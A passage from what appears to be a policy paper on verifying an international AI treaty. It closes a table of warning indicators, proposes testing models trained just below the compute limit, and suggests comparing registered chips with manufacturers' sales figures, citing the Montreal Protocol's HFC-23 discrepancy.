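| Decisions postponed because of a dispute under the other protocol | Two meetings in a row |
| Vacant technical posts in each inspectorate | More than a fifth, or twice the other's rate |

The first measurement is the most important, but it also misses the most, because evaluators can test only the models they know about and developers often keep training compute secret. The agency should therefore train or commission a few models just below the limit each year, under strict security, and test them. This would cost far less than a frontier training run and would show directly whether the limit still works.

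Self-reported data need an outside check too. The parties to the Montreal Protocol are still trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports account for. An evaluator of an AI treaty could similarly compare the number of chips that parties have registered with the number that manufacturers have sold. If the gap grows for two years in a row, either the reports are unreliable or someone is hiding chips.
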